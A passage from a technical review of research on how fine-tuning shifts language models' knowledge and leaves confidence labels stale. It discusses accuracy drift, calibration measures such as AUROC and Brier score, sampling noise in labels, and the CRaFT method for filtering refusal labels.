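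One of his explanations is that short replies leave less room for reasoning errors. This could explain the difference from the control, but the original model's replies were short too. It wrote "Answer: C", while the trained model wrote "c." followed by the text of the option. Both formats put the letter first, so the trained model had no extra room to reason before choosing. He also suggests that the training made the model less likely to commit to a wrong option, or that it linked high confidence to correct answers in a way that influenced the choice, but no experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

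Grading could also have contributed. Each format had its own parser, and Cacioli reports checking only the original model's parser against all of that model's replies. Comparing the probabilities that each model assigned to the four letters would avoid this problem, because it needs no parser.

If the trained model really chooses the right option more often, labels computed before training are too low, whether the model gained knowledge or only a better way of answering. If the parser misread the model's replies, the labels may still be accurate.

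### What wrong answers do to accuracy

Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) give the clearest warning about training on wrong answers in *Uncertainty Distillation*. They sampled 100 answers per question from two open models, or 1,000 from smaller ones, and counted how often each distinct answer appeared. They used an answer key to convert these frequencies into probabilities of being correct. Each training text paired an answer with one of five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".

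Wrong answers supply most of this method's examples of low confidence, but training on them can also make the model give them more often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 900 times and the same wrong answer 100 times. The training set may then contain one copy of each answer, with the right one marked as very high confidence and the wrong one as very low confidence. A model that learned both equally well would give the wrong answer half the time, up from a tenth.

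Hager and colleagues tested this by varying how many wrong answers they allowed per question. The accuracy of Instruct-T5, a small model they had tuned to follow instructions, was 52.9% with no wrong answers, 48.6% with one, 44.9% with two and 44.7% with three. Its AUROC rose from 0.723 to 0.757 over the same range. The accuracy of FLAN-T5, whose earlier training had included the questions, stayed between 60.9% and 62.0%. They recommend using few wrong answers, and allowed at most one per question in their main experiments.

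Instruct-T5 had scored only 38.7% before confidence training, so even the version with three wrong answers was an improvement. This is probably because the answer key was used to select the correct answer from the model's own samples. Training on that answer gave the model information about which of its guesses was right, even though the model had produced all the text itself. However, FLAN-T5 fell from 65.7% to 61.4% with two wrong answers per question, and another small model, tested on reading comprehension, fell from 81.1% to 71.1%.

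The results for the two larger models depend on which measure of the untrained model's accuracy is used as the baseline. Hager and colleagues asked the model only for an answer when they computed the labels, but asked for its confidence as well when they tested the trained model. They report the untrained model's accuracy with both prompts.

| Model and test | Untrained, labeling prompt | Untrained, confidence prompt | Trained, confidence prompt |
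|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 55.1% | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 51.1% | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 73.8% | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 67.3% | 68.5% | 65.3% |

With the prompt held fixed, training lowered accuracy in all four cases, by between 1 and 8 points. On MMLU, the trained models still did better than the labels implied, because changing the prompt had raised accuracy by more than training lowered it. A developer who compared only the first and last columns would wrongly conclude that confidence training had improved the model. That comparison is still the right one for checking whether the labels match the trained model's accuracy, but the mismatch comes from both the prompt change and drift.

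### Stable averages in larger models

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth measured accuracy again after training (*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, 2025). They used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, and Llama-3.1-70B. For each question, they sampled ten answers and calculated the share that matched the most common one. The question's confidence label was the average accuracy across all questions with the same share, plus a little random noise. The training text paired this label with the most common answer, whether it was right or wrong.

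GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on new questions of the kind it had trained on changed by an average of 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 3, but the individual results varied.

| Trained on | Tested on | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard multiple choice) | MMLU-Pro | 30% → 33% | 38% → 45% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | GSM8K | 21% → 21% | 29% → 28% |
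| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 49% → 50% | 64% → 64% |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 21% → 6% | 30% → 27% |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 30% → 26% | 38% → 40% |

After confidence training on trivia, GPT-4.1-mini lost most of its ability to answer the mathematics questions, while its trivia accuracy barely changed. A developer who retested the model only on trivia would have missed this. Any confidence labels computed for the mathematics questions before this training would now be 15 points too high on average.

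Steyvers and colleagues expected accuracy to stay stable because the training repeats the model's own most common answer and uses no answer key to correct it. That can't be the whole explanation, since Cacioli also trained Gemma on its own most common answers and its accuracy clearly fell. The models differ greatly in size and the training settings also differ, so it's unclear from this comparison which difference matters.

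Stable average accuracy could also hide changes on the training questions. If a model gives the correct answer "Ouagadougou" six times in ten, the training text repeats that answer with a confidence of 60%. A model that memorizes this text will give the right answer every time, so the label should then be 100%. On another question, the model may give the right answer three times in ten and the same wrong answer six times. Training on the wrong answer pushes accuracy on that question towards zero. Over many questions, the two effects can cancel out. They matter mainly when the model samples its answers, since a model that always picks its most likely answer would usually have given the most common one before training too.

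Nobody has checked for this, because both studies tested accuracy on questions outside the training set. Steyvers and colleagues have published their models' replies, so anyone could at least count how many answers to the test questions changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

### Scoring confidence against the old labels

Other studies score confidence against the original model's accuracy, as Lin and colleagues did in 2022. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. They added LoRA matrices and a small output for the prediction. They trained and scored the predictions against the probability that the original model, without these additions, assigned to the correct option.

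Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the new output had a correlation of 0.73 with the accuracy measured before training, on held-out topics. Yax and colleagues did not measure accuracy again, and they explain that the added matrices leave the network unable to answer questions.

This is harmless if a developer removes the matrices before the model answers, because the answers then come from the original model, whose labels are still correct. It would be a serious mistake to treat the score as the calibration of a single model that both answers and states its confidence.

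A score against old labels can't reveal staleness. If the model states confidence s on a question, its squared error against the old label c0 is (s − c0)², which is zero when s equals c0, whatever the model's current accuracy c1. The expected Brier score on its current answers is c1(1 − c1) + (s − c1)², which depends on c1. Scoring against old labels also penalizes a model for adjusting correctly. If accuracy rises from 20% to 80% and stated confidence rises with it, the squared error against the old label is 0.36, although the new confidence is exactly right.

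In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. They scored its choices once against the agreement among stored samples from the original model, and once against the model's current answers. The first score rose by 0.12 and the second by 0.05. On mathematics, the first rose from 0.61 to 0.75, while the second went from 0.75 to 0.74. This does not prove that the stored scores had gone stale, because agreement among samples differs from correctness even in an unchanged model, and the two scores used different pairs of questions. But a developer who looked only at the first score would have reported a large improvement in mathematics that users would not see.

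Yax and colleagues also found that on questions close to the training data, the trained predictions followed the original model's accuracy. On more distant questions, they followed how strongly the model favoured one option, even where that option was wrong. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical questions and was tested on new medical topics, its predictions correlated 0.94 with this preference and 0.81 with accuracy. On simple arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.99. A stale label would probably do most harm near the training data, where the model seems to rely on what it learned about its past accuracy. The study can't confirm this, because the answers it scored never changed.

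### Ten samples can look like learning

To find which questions have stale labels, a developer has to label the questions again with the trained model. Some labels will change even if the model hasn't, because each one is estimated from a small number of samples.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time. The chance that ten samples contain no correct answer is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, and in that case the question gets a label of 0%. If the developer then draws ten more samples, there is about an 89% chance that at least one is correct, which would make the question appear to have gone from unknown to partly known even though the model had not changed.

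This is an example of regression to the mean. A group of questions selected for extreme first scores will usually score closer to the average the second time, because luck contributed to some of the first scores and is unlikely to repeat. If 1,000 questions all had a true accuracy of 20%, about 107 would score zero at first and average 20% on a second draw. Another 121 would score 40% or more at first, and their average would fall from 43% to 20% on the second draw, which looks like forgetting. The mean over all 1,000 questions would stay at about 20%.

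The size of regression to the mean depends on the mix of questions. If true accuracies were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, questions with no correct answers out of ten would average 1/12, or about 8%, on the next draw, and questions with ten out of ten would average 92%. That apparent gain or loss of 8 points is about as large as the drop in the Gemma study. The effect is smaller when the model answers most questions either always correctly or always incorrectly, as appears to have been the case with Cacioli's trivia questions. Regression to the mean does not explain his 7.6-point loss, because he did not select the test questions by their first scores.

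More samples reduce the error in a label but take more GPU time. At a true accuracy of 20%, the standard error is 12.6 points with ten samples, 4 with 100, and 1.3 with 1,000. Hager and colleagues used 350 hours of GPU time to sample answers for one of their datasets, while fine-tuning each of the larger models took three hours on two GPUs. For multiple-choice questions, a developer can avoid sampling by reading the probability of the correct option directly from the model, as Yax and colleagues did.

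### Labeling twice to measure the noise

To control for sampling error, the developer can label every question twice with the original model, using fresh random samples each time, and once with the trained model. This adds only one labeling to a simple before-and-after comparison. All three labelings must use the same prompt, sampling settings, number of samples and grading. The differences between the original model's two sets show how many labels change without training. If more labels differ between its first set and the trained model's set, the excess is evidence of drift.

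As an invented example, take 2,000 questions, with 500 each at true accuracies of 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. Training teaches the model 100 of the questions it always got wrong and makes it lose 200 that it always got right, leaving the rest unchanged. With ten samples per question, the expected results are:

| First label from the original model | Questions | Changed when the original model is labeled again | Changed when the trained model is labeled |
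|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 correct | 554 | 48 now have at least one correct answer | 148 now have at least one correct answer |
| 10 of 10 correct | 554 | 48 now have at least one wrong answer | 248 now have at least one wrong answer |

Without the second labeling, the developer would conclude that the model had improved on 148 questions and worsened on 248. Subtracting the 48 changes that occur anyway in each row gives the true figures of 100 and 200. Average accuracy fell by 5 points. From that drop alone, the developer could infer only that the staleness term in the Brier score is at least 0.0025. The actual value is 0.15, because 300 of the 2,000 labels are completely wrong.

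The same subtraction works for the size of the changes. In this example, the mean squared difference between the original model's two sets of labels is 0.016, all of it noise. The mean squared difference between the original model's first set and the trained model's labels is 0.166. Subtracting the noise leaves 0.15, which is the staleness term. This estimate is generally slightly off, because the amount of noise changes when accuracy does. The developer can remove the bias by labeling the trained model a second time. For each question, the developer multiplies the change between the two models' first labels by the change between their second labels, then averages the products. The errors in the two changes are independent, so they cancel on average and leave the mean of (c0 − c1)².

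The second set of original labels also gives a fair baseline for each group. The 554 questions that first scored zero have a true average accuracy of about 2%, which the second labeling would show. The trained model scores 20% on them, so the real gain is 18 points, rather than the 20 we would calculate from the first labels alone.

A standard formula can estimate sampling noise from a single set of labels, but it assumes independent samples and consistent grading. Labeling the questions a second time also includes the grader's random errors, which matters when another language model judges whether free-form answers are correct. A random sample of a few hundred training questions is enough to show whether many labels have changed, provided the developer chooses them without looking at their first scores.

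## Does stated confidence adjust when knowledge changes?

In most experiments, a model's confidence did not reliably follow changes in its knowledge. Some models' confidence stayed low on answers they had just learned, and one model's confidence rose on questions where its accuracy had fallen. If confidence adjusted automatically, stale labels would do little harm, because a model that learned a fact would become more confident in it whatever number an old training file contained.

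Nearly all of this evidence comes from models not trained on confidence labels. It directly measures whether confidence follows changes in knowledge, but we have to infer how a model that had learned stale labels would behave.

### Seven models, before and after new facts

Fu and colleagues asked each of their seven open models "Can you answer this question correctly?" before it gave an answer. They divided the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and counted any result above 0.5 as a claim that the model could answer. This self-judgment is close to stated confidence because the model answers a question about itself, but it doesn't write out a number.

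They then trained the models on facts and asked again. The table's share of questions judged answerable is calculated from their rounded error rates, so it could be off by about a percentage point.

| Model | Accuracy | Questions judged answerable | AUROC of self-judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20% → 22% | 25% → 1% | 0.519 → 0.503 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% → 41% | 58% → 63% | 0.529 → 0.494 |
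| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% → 51% | 17% → 16% | 0.739 → 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% → 60% | 66% → 51% | 0.724 → 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66% → 72% | 70% → 78% | 0.762 → 0.766 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% → 72% | 82% → 87% | 0.819 → 0.793 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 76% | 83% → 74% | 0.672 → 0.634 |

AUROC fell in six of the seven models, but by more than 0.05 in only one. That model, Qwen2.5-3B, gained the most accuracy, and its stated confidence almost stopped distinguishing the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

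After training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 7 points, but the share of questions it classified as answerable fell by 15 points. Omissions, the questions it answered correctly but classified as beyond its ability, rose from 20% to 39% of its correct answers. A system that passes questions classified this way to a stronger model would now pass on many that Qwen2.5-7B could answer.

In the two largest Qwen models, the illusion rate rose instead. Fu and colleagues define it as the share of wrongly answered questions that the model classifies as within its ability. In the 32B model it rose from 62% to 73%, although these errors made up about 20% of all questions both before and after training. The rate rose because the model answered fewer questions wrongly after training, and most of the reduction came from questions it had correctly classified as beyond its ability. The number of questions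 it classified as within its ability rose about as much as its accuracy did, so its confidence adjusted fairly well.

A delay in updating its judgments can't fully explain the failure in Qwen2.5-3B. The share of all questions that the model both answered correctly and judged answerable fell from about 12% before training to 7% afterwards. If training had only added correct answers and left every judgment unchanged, this share couldn't have fallen. The model must have begun to answer some of these questions incorrectly or judge them unanswerable.

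Fu and colleagues also trained the models on judgments, with correctness as the target, which raised AUROC in all seven. When they trained on facts and then on judgments, AUROC ended 0.020 to 0.248 above its original value in every model, and the models kept most of their gain in accuracy. The models could therefore learn to judge their new knowledge, but they needed separate training.

A model that ranked questions better could still be overconfident. After training on facts and then judgments, the 14B model judged roughly 92% of questions answerable and answered 71% correctly. Its AUROC was 0.830, so a developer could correct much of the overconfidence by requiring a higher probability of "yes" before counting a question as answerable.

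In a separate experiment with stricter grading, AUROC moved in the same direction as in the table for all six Qwen sizes, but it fell much further for the 7B model, from 0.735 to 0.592. Two older models, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, scored close to 0.5 before any training and exactly 0.500 after training on facts, on judgments or on both. They showed almost no ability to judge their own answers before training, and none of the three kinds of training improved it.

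### A larger update on trivia

Fu and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B again, but with different questions and training, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table above. They trained the model for five epochs on 5,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and kept another 1,000 for testing. They scored confidence by the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer.

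| Measure | Trained questions | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.0% → 87.4% | 67.2% → 54.6% |
| AUROC of self-judgment | 0.702 → 0.458 | 0.688 → 0.519 |
| AUROC of answer probability | 0.723 → 0.590 | 0.730 → 0.541 |

After the update, the model rated almost every question as answerable, whereas before it had done so for about 81% of the held-out questions. Its confidence rose while its accuracy fell by 13 points, as would happen if confidence responded to learning new facts but not to losing others.

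The model got only 13% of the trained questions wrong, so claiming to know them all left its average confidence not far off. But its AUROC of 0.458 means it tended to give slightly higher confidence to the questions it still got wrong. A developer looking for the remaining errors would have done better choosing questions at random than using the confidence score.

The size of the drop in AUROC depends on the training run. In three further runs with larger batches, held-out accuracy fell to about 52%, but AUROC fell only from 0.688 to an average of 0.627, about a third of the drop in the main run.

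Forgetting doesn't explain all of the damage. Fu and colleagues' own method teaches facts by training on corrected versions of the model's answers. With this method, held-out accuracy stayed at 68%, but AUROC still fell to 0.603. A developer who checked only held-out accuracy would have missed the drop in AUROC.

A narrower update did less harm. Fu and colleagues inserted 200 facts into a model using MEMIT, a technique that writes facts directly into selected weights. Accuracy on those facts rose from 3.5% to 64%. On 1,000 other questions, accuracy barely changed and AUROC fell only from 0.726 to 0.709. On the inserted facts, AUROC was 0.553 after the edit, so the model's confidence hardly separated the facts it had learned from those it hadn't. With only 200 questions, that score can't be distinguished from chance.

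### Why self-judgment could come apart from knowledge

Fu and colleagues looked for the layers that produce the self-judgment. They corrupted the model's representation of the subject of a question, such as a person's name, then restored its internal state one layer at a time to see where restoring it brought back the original "yes" or "no". Recovery was strongest about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier researchers had used the same technique to trace factual recall to layers about one-third of the way through.

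Training on facts mostly changed the early and middle layers, while training on judgments mostly changed the late ones. This may explain the mismatch, since fact training would alter what the model recalls but do little to change how the later layers interpret it. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not test whether fact training would preserve self-judgment if it changed different layers. They also caution that the locations of these changes depend on the prompts they used.

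Self-judgment also responds to cues that usually, but not always, accompany knowledge. In a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to judge itself, putting a few unrelated words before a question cut the average probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.18, even though accuracy rose slightly, from 40.8% to 42.4%. Putting a false but related sentence before the question instead raised the probability to 0.77 and slightly lowered accuracy.

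Agreement among the model's answers had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues selected 1,149 questions that the model got wrong all 16 times. The average probability of "yes" was 0.41 when its wrong answers varied widely and 0.81 when it nearly always gave the same wrong answer.

Fact training could strengthen such cues without making the answers correct. A model trained to give short, definite answers to 5,000 questions may settle on one answer more readily when asked something else, and its stated confidence may rise as a result. This would fit the claims of near-total knowledge after the trivia update, but no one has tested it. It also can't explain why stated confidence fell in some of the seven models.

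### Imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions

Earlier research examined what fine-tuned models do when they don't know an answer. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed that a model learns a "blind guess" from the unfamiliar questions in its training data. Because it can't connect each of these questions to its answer, it reduces its training error by learning which responses go with unfamiliar questions in general. It then gives those responses when a new question is unfamiliar.

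They tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. In one training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. Another had the same familiar questions, but the answers to the unfamiliar ones were always B or C. As test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C. Since only the unfamiliar examples differed, this is good causal evidence that they determine the model's default prediction for unfamiliar questions.

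Kang and colleagues ran a test with refusals that is closer to the problem of stale labels. They replaced the answers to unfamiliar trivia questions with "I don't know", and the model learned to refuse more often as questions became less familiar. When they placed the same number of refusals on randomly chosen questions, the refusal rate no longer depended on familiarity. Knowledge drift could make old refusal labels more like these random ones, because the more the model's knowledge changes, the less the labels match what it currently knows.

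Kang and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a given answer was correct. When all the unfamiliar training examples contained correct answers, the model's predictions for unfamiliar test questions moved towards "correct", regardless of whether the answers were right, and when all of them contained wrong answers, the predictions moved towards "wrong". None of these experiments changed the model's knowledge after the researchers had measured it, so they show how labels on unfamiliar examples affect the model's output on other unfamiliar questions, but not how often labels go stale.

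An invented example shows what could follow. Suppose a training set has 1,000 questions that the current model can't answer. Of these, 800 carry an accurate label of 5%, and 200 carry a stale label of 95%, because the labeling model knew the answers and a later update erased them. If the model can't tell the two groups apart and predicts one number s for all of them, it minimizes the sum of (s − label)² by choosing the mean:

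s = 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 95% = 23%.

The stale labels would then raise confidence from 5% to 23% on every unfamiliar question, including those outside the training set. A model trained to write its confidence as text would instead learn the mix of labels. It would write "95%" about one time in five when sampled, but would still write "5%" if it always picked the most likely text. The stale labels would affect other unfamiliar questions less if the model kept traces of the 200 lost facts, since it could then treat the questions about those facts differently.

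Beyond the training questions, stale labels that are too low should do less harm than labels that are too high. If low labels lead the model to default to low confidence on other unfamiliar questions, that will usually be appropriate. This assumes that Kang and colleagues' account also holds for stated confidence.

### When new knowledge improved calibration

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that familiar training data made models overconfident and new knowledge improved calibration, which appears to be the opposite conclusion. They sorted questions using Gekhman and colleagues' method, kept only those the model knew best and those it didn't know, and fine-tuned Llama3-8B on six equal-sized mixtures of the two. Their main test used OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

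The researchers used the probability of the model's chosen option as its confidence and measured calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). This measure sorts answers into ten bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, giving more weight to bands with more answers. ECE rose with the share of known questions. The same happened with three other models, on medical and mathematical questions, and when the researchers updated all of the weights instead of using LoRA.

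When Llama3-8B trained on known questions, its test accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. By step 600, it gave average probabilities above 85% to both right and wrong answers. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. Its confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.77 after training on known questions.

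This comparison between two kinds of fine-tuning shows that new facts led to better calibration than familiar ones did. That doesn't mean new facts left the model better calibrated than it was before training. Fu and colleagues made that before-and-after comparison, so both results can be true.

The multiple-choice format may also have helped. A model that knows nothing about a question will sometimes pick the right option by chance, so one that never does over many attempts probably prefers a particular wrong option. Training on many of the "unknown" questions may therefore have corrected mistaken beliefs. Training against a model's existing preferences could hold down its confidence, whereas teaching it an obscure birth date would not.

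Removing known questions from the training data did not reliably improve calibration. When Wang, Shi and colleagues deleted a quarter of them from two ordinary training sets, calibration improved on one and worsened on the other.

### The even split across 216 comparisons

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers a much wider range of tests. It reports twelve confidence scores for six models on three tasks, before and after fine-tuning, for 216 comparisons in all. The tasks were translation from English to Afrikaans, answering questions about a passage, and school mathematics. Some scores use the probabilities of the words in an output and others measure how much repeated outputs differ, but none uses the model's stated confidence.

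The researchers report that calibration worsened in 112 comparisons, 43 of them with statistical significance, and improved in 104, 47 of them with statistical significance. They conclude that the direction of change can't be predicted from the original model.

The even split is partly an artefact of how the researchers counted. Some of the twelve scores rise with confidence, while others, such as the entropy of the next word, rise with uncertainty. The researchers did not reverse the second group before comparing them, so the same improvement could count as a gain for one score and a loss for another. On the passage questions, for example, the BART model's ranking improved under both measures, but its score rose by 0.626 with average word probability and fell by 0.638 with entropy.

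Fine-tuning improved two of the scores more often than it worsened them, and the effect depended heavily on the task. Average word probability, which has the expected sign, improved in 13 of 18 comparisons. It improved for all six models on the passage questions but worsened for four of the six in mathematics. One of the scores based on differences between repeated outputs improved in about 12 of 18 comparisons, once we account for its reversed sign.

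The calibration the researchers report here is really a measure of how well confidence ranks outputs by quality. They discard outputs in order of increasing confidence and track how quickly the average quality of the rest improves. Like AUROC, this measure doesn't depend on the absolute level of confidence.

They examined the level of confidence separately, by following individual outputs from the first epoch to the end of training. For Llama-3.1-8B on the passage questions, average word probability rose while quality fell in 51% of cases, and fell while quality rose in 12%. They also report that scores based on repeated outputs tended towards underconfidence. That finding is less secure, because the score they used rises when outputs disagree. If they did not reverse its sign here either, the drop they call underconfidence would mean that the outputs had come to agree more.

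Some models did not attempt the task properly before fine-tuning, and the researchers acknowledge that confidence in such outputs may mean little. When they compared the first epoch with the last, instead of starting before fine-tuning, only two of the losses were significant. Part of the change in the main comparison probably came from the models learning what the task was.

### Do the findings conflict?

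The disagreement does not seem to come from the kind of confidence measured. Ordinary fine-tuning directly raises the probability of the training answers, so answer probability should respond differently from a reply to "Can you answer this question correctly?" But when Fu and colleagues applied several kinds of confidence to the same model after the trivia update, none did well on the held-out questions. Answer probability had an AUROC of 0.541, percentages stated by the model had 0.478 or 0.529 depending on the prompt, and three measures of agreement among sampled answers had between 0.526 and 0.567.

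Self-judgment and answer probability mostly produced illusions, while agreement among samples produced fewer illusions but many more omissions. A developer could not have repaired the damage by switching between these confidence measures.

The type of task the models learned probably matters more. The passage questions in the 216 comparisons come with the text that contains the answer, so a model can improve at them without storing new facts. Translation and mathematics are also largely skills. Those results therefore provide little evidence about whether confidence follows changes in factual knowledge, which is the main concern with stale labels.

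The result on familiar data may help explain the trivia update. Qwen2.5-7B could already answer 68% of the 5,000 training questions, and Wang, Shi and colleagues found overconfidence in models trained on such mixtures of mostly familiar data. The size of the drop is harder to explain, because their model trained on known questions still had an AUROC of 0.77, while the AUROC of answer probability in the trivia experiment fell almost to chance.

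### Confidence trained before the facts changed

Two of Fu and colleagues' comparisons come closer to testing stale labels directly, because they involve a model that had already learned to judge itself. One used EliCal, a published set of LoRA matrices that other researchers had trained to improve a model's judgment of its own answers. With EliCal added, the original Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.810 on held-out trivia, while the model after the trivia update had 0.644.

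The lower AUROC can't be attributed to outdated judgment alone, because EliCal also changed the model's answers. Adding it to the updated model reduced accuracy on the trained questions from 87.4% to 64.8%, so the changes from EliCal and the update evidently interfered with each other.

In the other, cleaner comparison, Fu and colleagues taught the model facts, trained a separate set of matrices to judge its answers, and then froze those matrices while teaching the model two more batches of facts. AUROC on held-out questions fell slowly, from 0.798 to 0.776 and then 0.754. The illusion rate rose much faster, from 46% to 69% and then 75%.

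Held-out accuracy stayed between 64% and 66% throughout, so labels for those questions would still have been about right on average, even if some individual labels had gone stale. The model's confidence shifted anyway, because the frozen matrices were now applied to the internal states of a changed network. Checking that old labels still match a model's accuracy is therefore not enough, because a model that learned those labels may no longer output them.

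## Can labels that will go stale be spotted before training?

A developer can run a short trial of fine-tuning, see which questions the model gets better at, and remove the "I don't know" labels from those questions before the real training. The best-documented method of this kind improved a combined score of correct answers and errors in most tests. But its filter usually made the models refuse more often, even though removing outdated refusals should have made them refuse less.

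The trial measures knowledge drift directly, but not in the real training run. Nobody has checked whether the removed labels would have gone stale in that run.

### A rehearsal before training

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) proposed the method, CRaFT, in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*. They wanted to reduce over-refusal, where a model trained to say "I don't know" also refuses questions it could have answered correctly. They cite a fall in correct answers on TriviaQA from 45% to 29% after ordinary refusal tuning.

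They blame two kinds of conflict in the training data. In a static conflict, which exists before training starts, two questions look alike to the model, but one keeps its answer and the other gets "I don't know". In a dynamic conflict, the model becomes able to answer a question during training, but the target response is still "I don't know". A dynamic conflict is a stale label that has become too low. The term doesn't cover labels that become too high because the model forgets an answer.

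CRaFT has five steps:

1. Measure the original model's correctness, μ, and its certainty on every training question. On MMLU, μ is the probability that the model gives to the correct option, and certainty is high when one option gets most of the probability. On TriviaQA, μ is the share of ten sampled answers that match the key, and certainty is the average similarity between those answers.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model for three epochs on 1,000 questions that it already answers almost perfectly, with their normal answers. Zhu and colleagues call this rehearsal training.
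3. Measure correctness again with the rehearsed copy, and calculate Δμ, the new correctness minus the old.
4. Among the questions labeled unknown, keep only those with a negative Δμ.
5. Select the known questions with the highest certainty and the remaining unknown questions with the lowest, in a ratio of one to four. Replace the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know", and train the original model on this set.

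(The printed formula for Δμ subtracts the old certainty from the new correctness. This must be a slip, because the appendix defines Δμ as the difference between the two correctness values.)

On TriviaQA, the fourth step removes the questions that the model should most clearly refuse. If the model gets a question wrong all ten times, μ is zero and cannot fall, so the rule removes the question even if the model still can't answer it. In a figure caption, Zhu and colleagues describe removing only questions with a positive Δμ, which would keep these questions. The difference hardly matters on MMLU, where probabilities almost never stay exactly the same.

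Rehearsing on familiar questions shows how a model changes when fine-tuning adds no new facts. It can't identify labels that new facts will make stale unless the rehearsal includes those facts. The rehearsal data also contains no refusals, though they make up four-fifths of the final training set. For LLaMA3-8B on TriviaQA, the rehearsal used only an eighth of the final learning rate, so it may have missed some of the changes that the final training would cause.

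### What the counts measure

Zhu and colleagues counted how many questions with μ below 0.5 rose after rehearsals of different sizes, using LLaMA3-8B.

| Test | Rehearsal examples | Questions below 0.5 | Questions that rose | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 200 | 5,175 | 3,318 | 64% |
| MMLU | 500 | 5,175 | 3,252 | 63% |
| MMLU | 1,000 | 5,175 | 3,571 | 69% |
| MMLU | 1,629 | 5,175 | 3,551 | 69% |
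| TriviaQA | 200 | 42,457 | 5,102 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 1,000 | 42,457 | 5,034 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 3,000 | 42,457 | 5,061 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 8,000 | 42,457 | 9,553 | 22.5% |

These counts are upper limits on how many "I don't know" labels went stale during the rehearsal, and the true numbers could be far lower. A question that rises from 5% to 6% counts the same as one that rises from 45% to 95%, but only the second crosses the threshold and makes its label wrong.

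The figures also do not establish that MMLU labels drift five times as often as TriviaQA labels. The MMLU labels are probabilities, which can change by any amount, while the TriviaQA labels are shares of ten answers, which change only in steps of 10 points. The training differed too, since LoRA was used for MMLU and all the weights were updated for TriviaQA.

The MMLU counts could also be explained without any new ability. After rehearsal on 1,000 examples, the probability of the correct option rose on 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5, but on only 13% of the 8,867 others. This would happen if the rehearsed model spread its probability more evenly over the four options. The correct option would gain probability where it had little and lose it where it had a lot, and the model could still choose the same answers.

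Regression to the mean could explain many of the roughly 5,000 rises on TriviaQA, especially since their number barely changed between 200 and 3,000 rehearsal examples. It can't explain why the number nearly doubled at 8,000. Labeling the original model twice would have shown how many rises were noise, but Zhu and colleagues don't report doing this.

### Did removing these labels help?

Zhu and colleagues judge a trained model by its Truthful Helpfulness Score. With all rates in percent, the formula reduces to

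score = correct answers − errors × (original model's correct answers ÷ original model's errors).

The original LLaMA3-8B got 66.8% of MMLU right and 33.1% wrong. Because it scores zero, each percentage point of wrong answers cancels about two points of correct answers.

The researchers tested the drift filter and the selection by certainty separately and together. The baseline, refusal tuning on labels from the original model, uses neither. ARC-c is a multiple-choice science exam, and NaturalQuestions contains questions people typed into a search engine. The models were not trained on either dataset.

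| Model and test | Baseline | Certainty only | Drift filter only | Both (CRaFT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, MMLU | 11.3 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, ARC-c | 11.1 | 13.5 | 13.9 | 12.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, TriviaQA | 19.7 | 21.1 | 20.1 | 23.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, NaturalQuestions | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, MMLU | 20.4 | 27.2 | 25.0 | 34.0 |
| LLaMA3-8B, ARC-c | 12.2 | 13.9 | 6.5 | 21.4 |
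| LLaMA3-8B, TriviaQA | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.5 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B, NaturalQuestions | −0.1 | −5.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

Adding the drift filter to selection by certainty raised the score in six of the eight comparisons. LLaMA3-8B gained 6 to 9 points on all four tests, including a rise from 27.2 to 34.0 on MMLU. LLaMA2-7B scored slightly higher without the filter on both multiple-choice exams. Used alone, the filter beat the baseline by less than 3 points in most cases, and on ARC-c it cut LLaMA3-8B's score almost in half.

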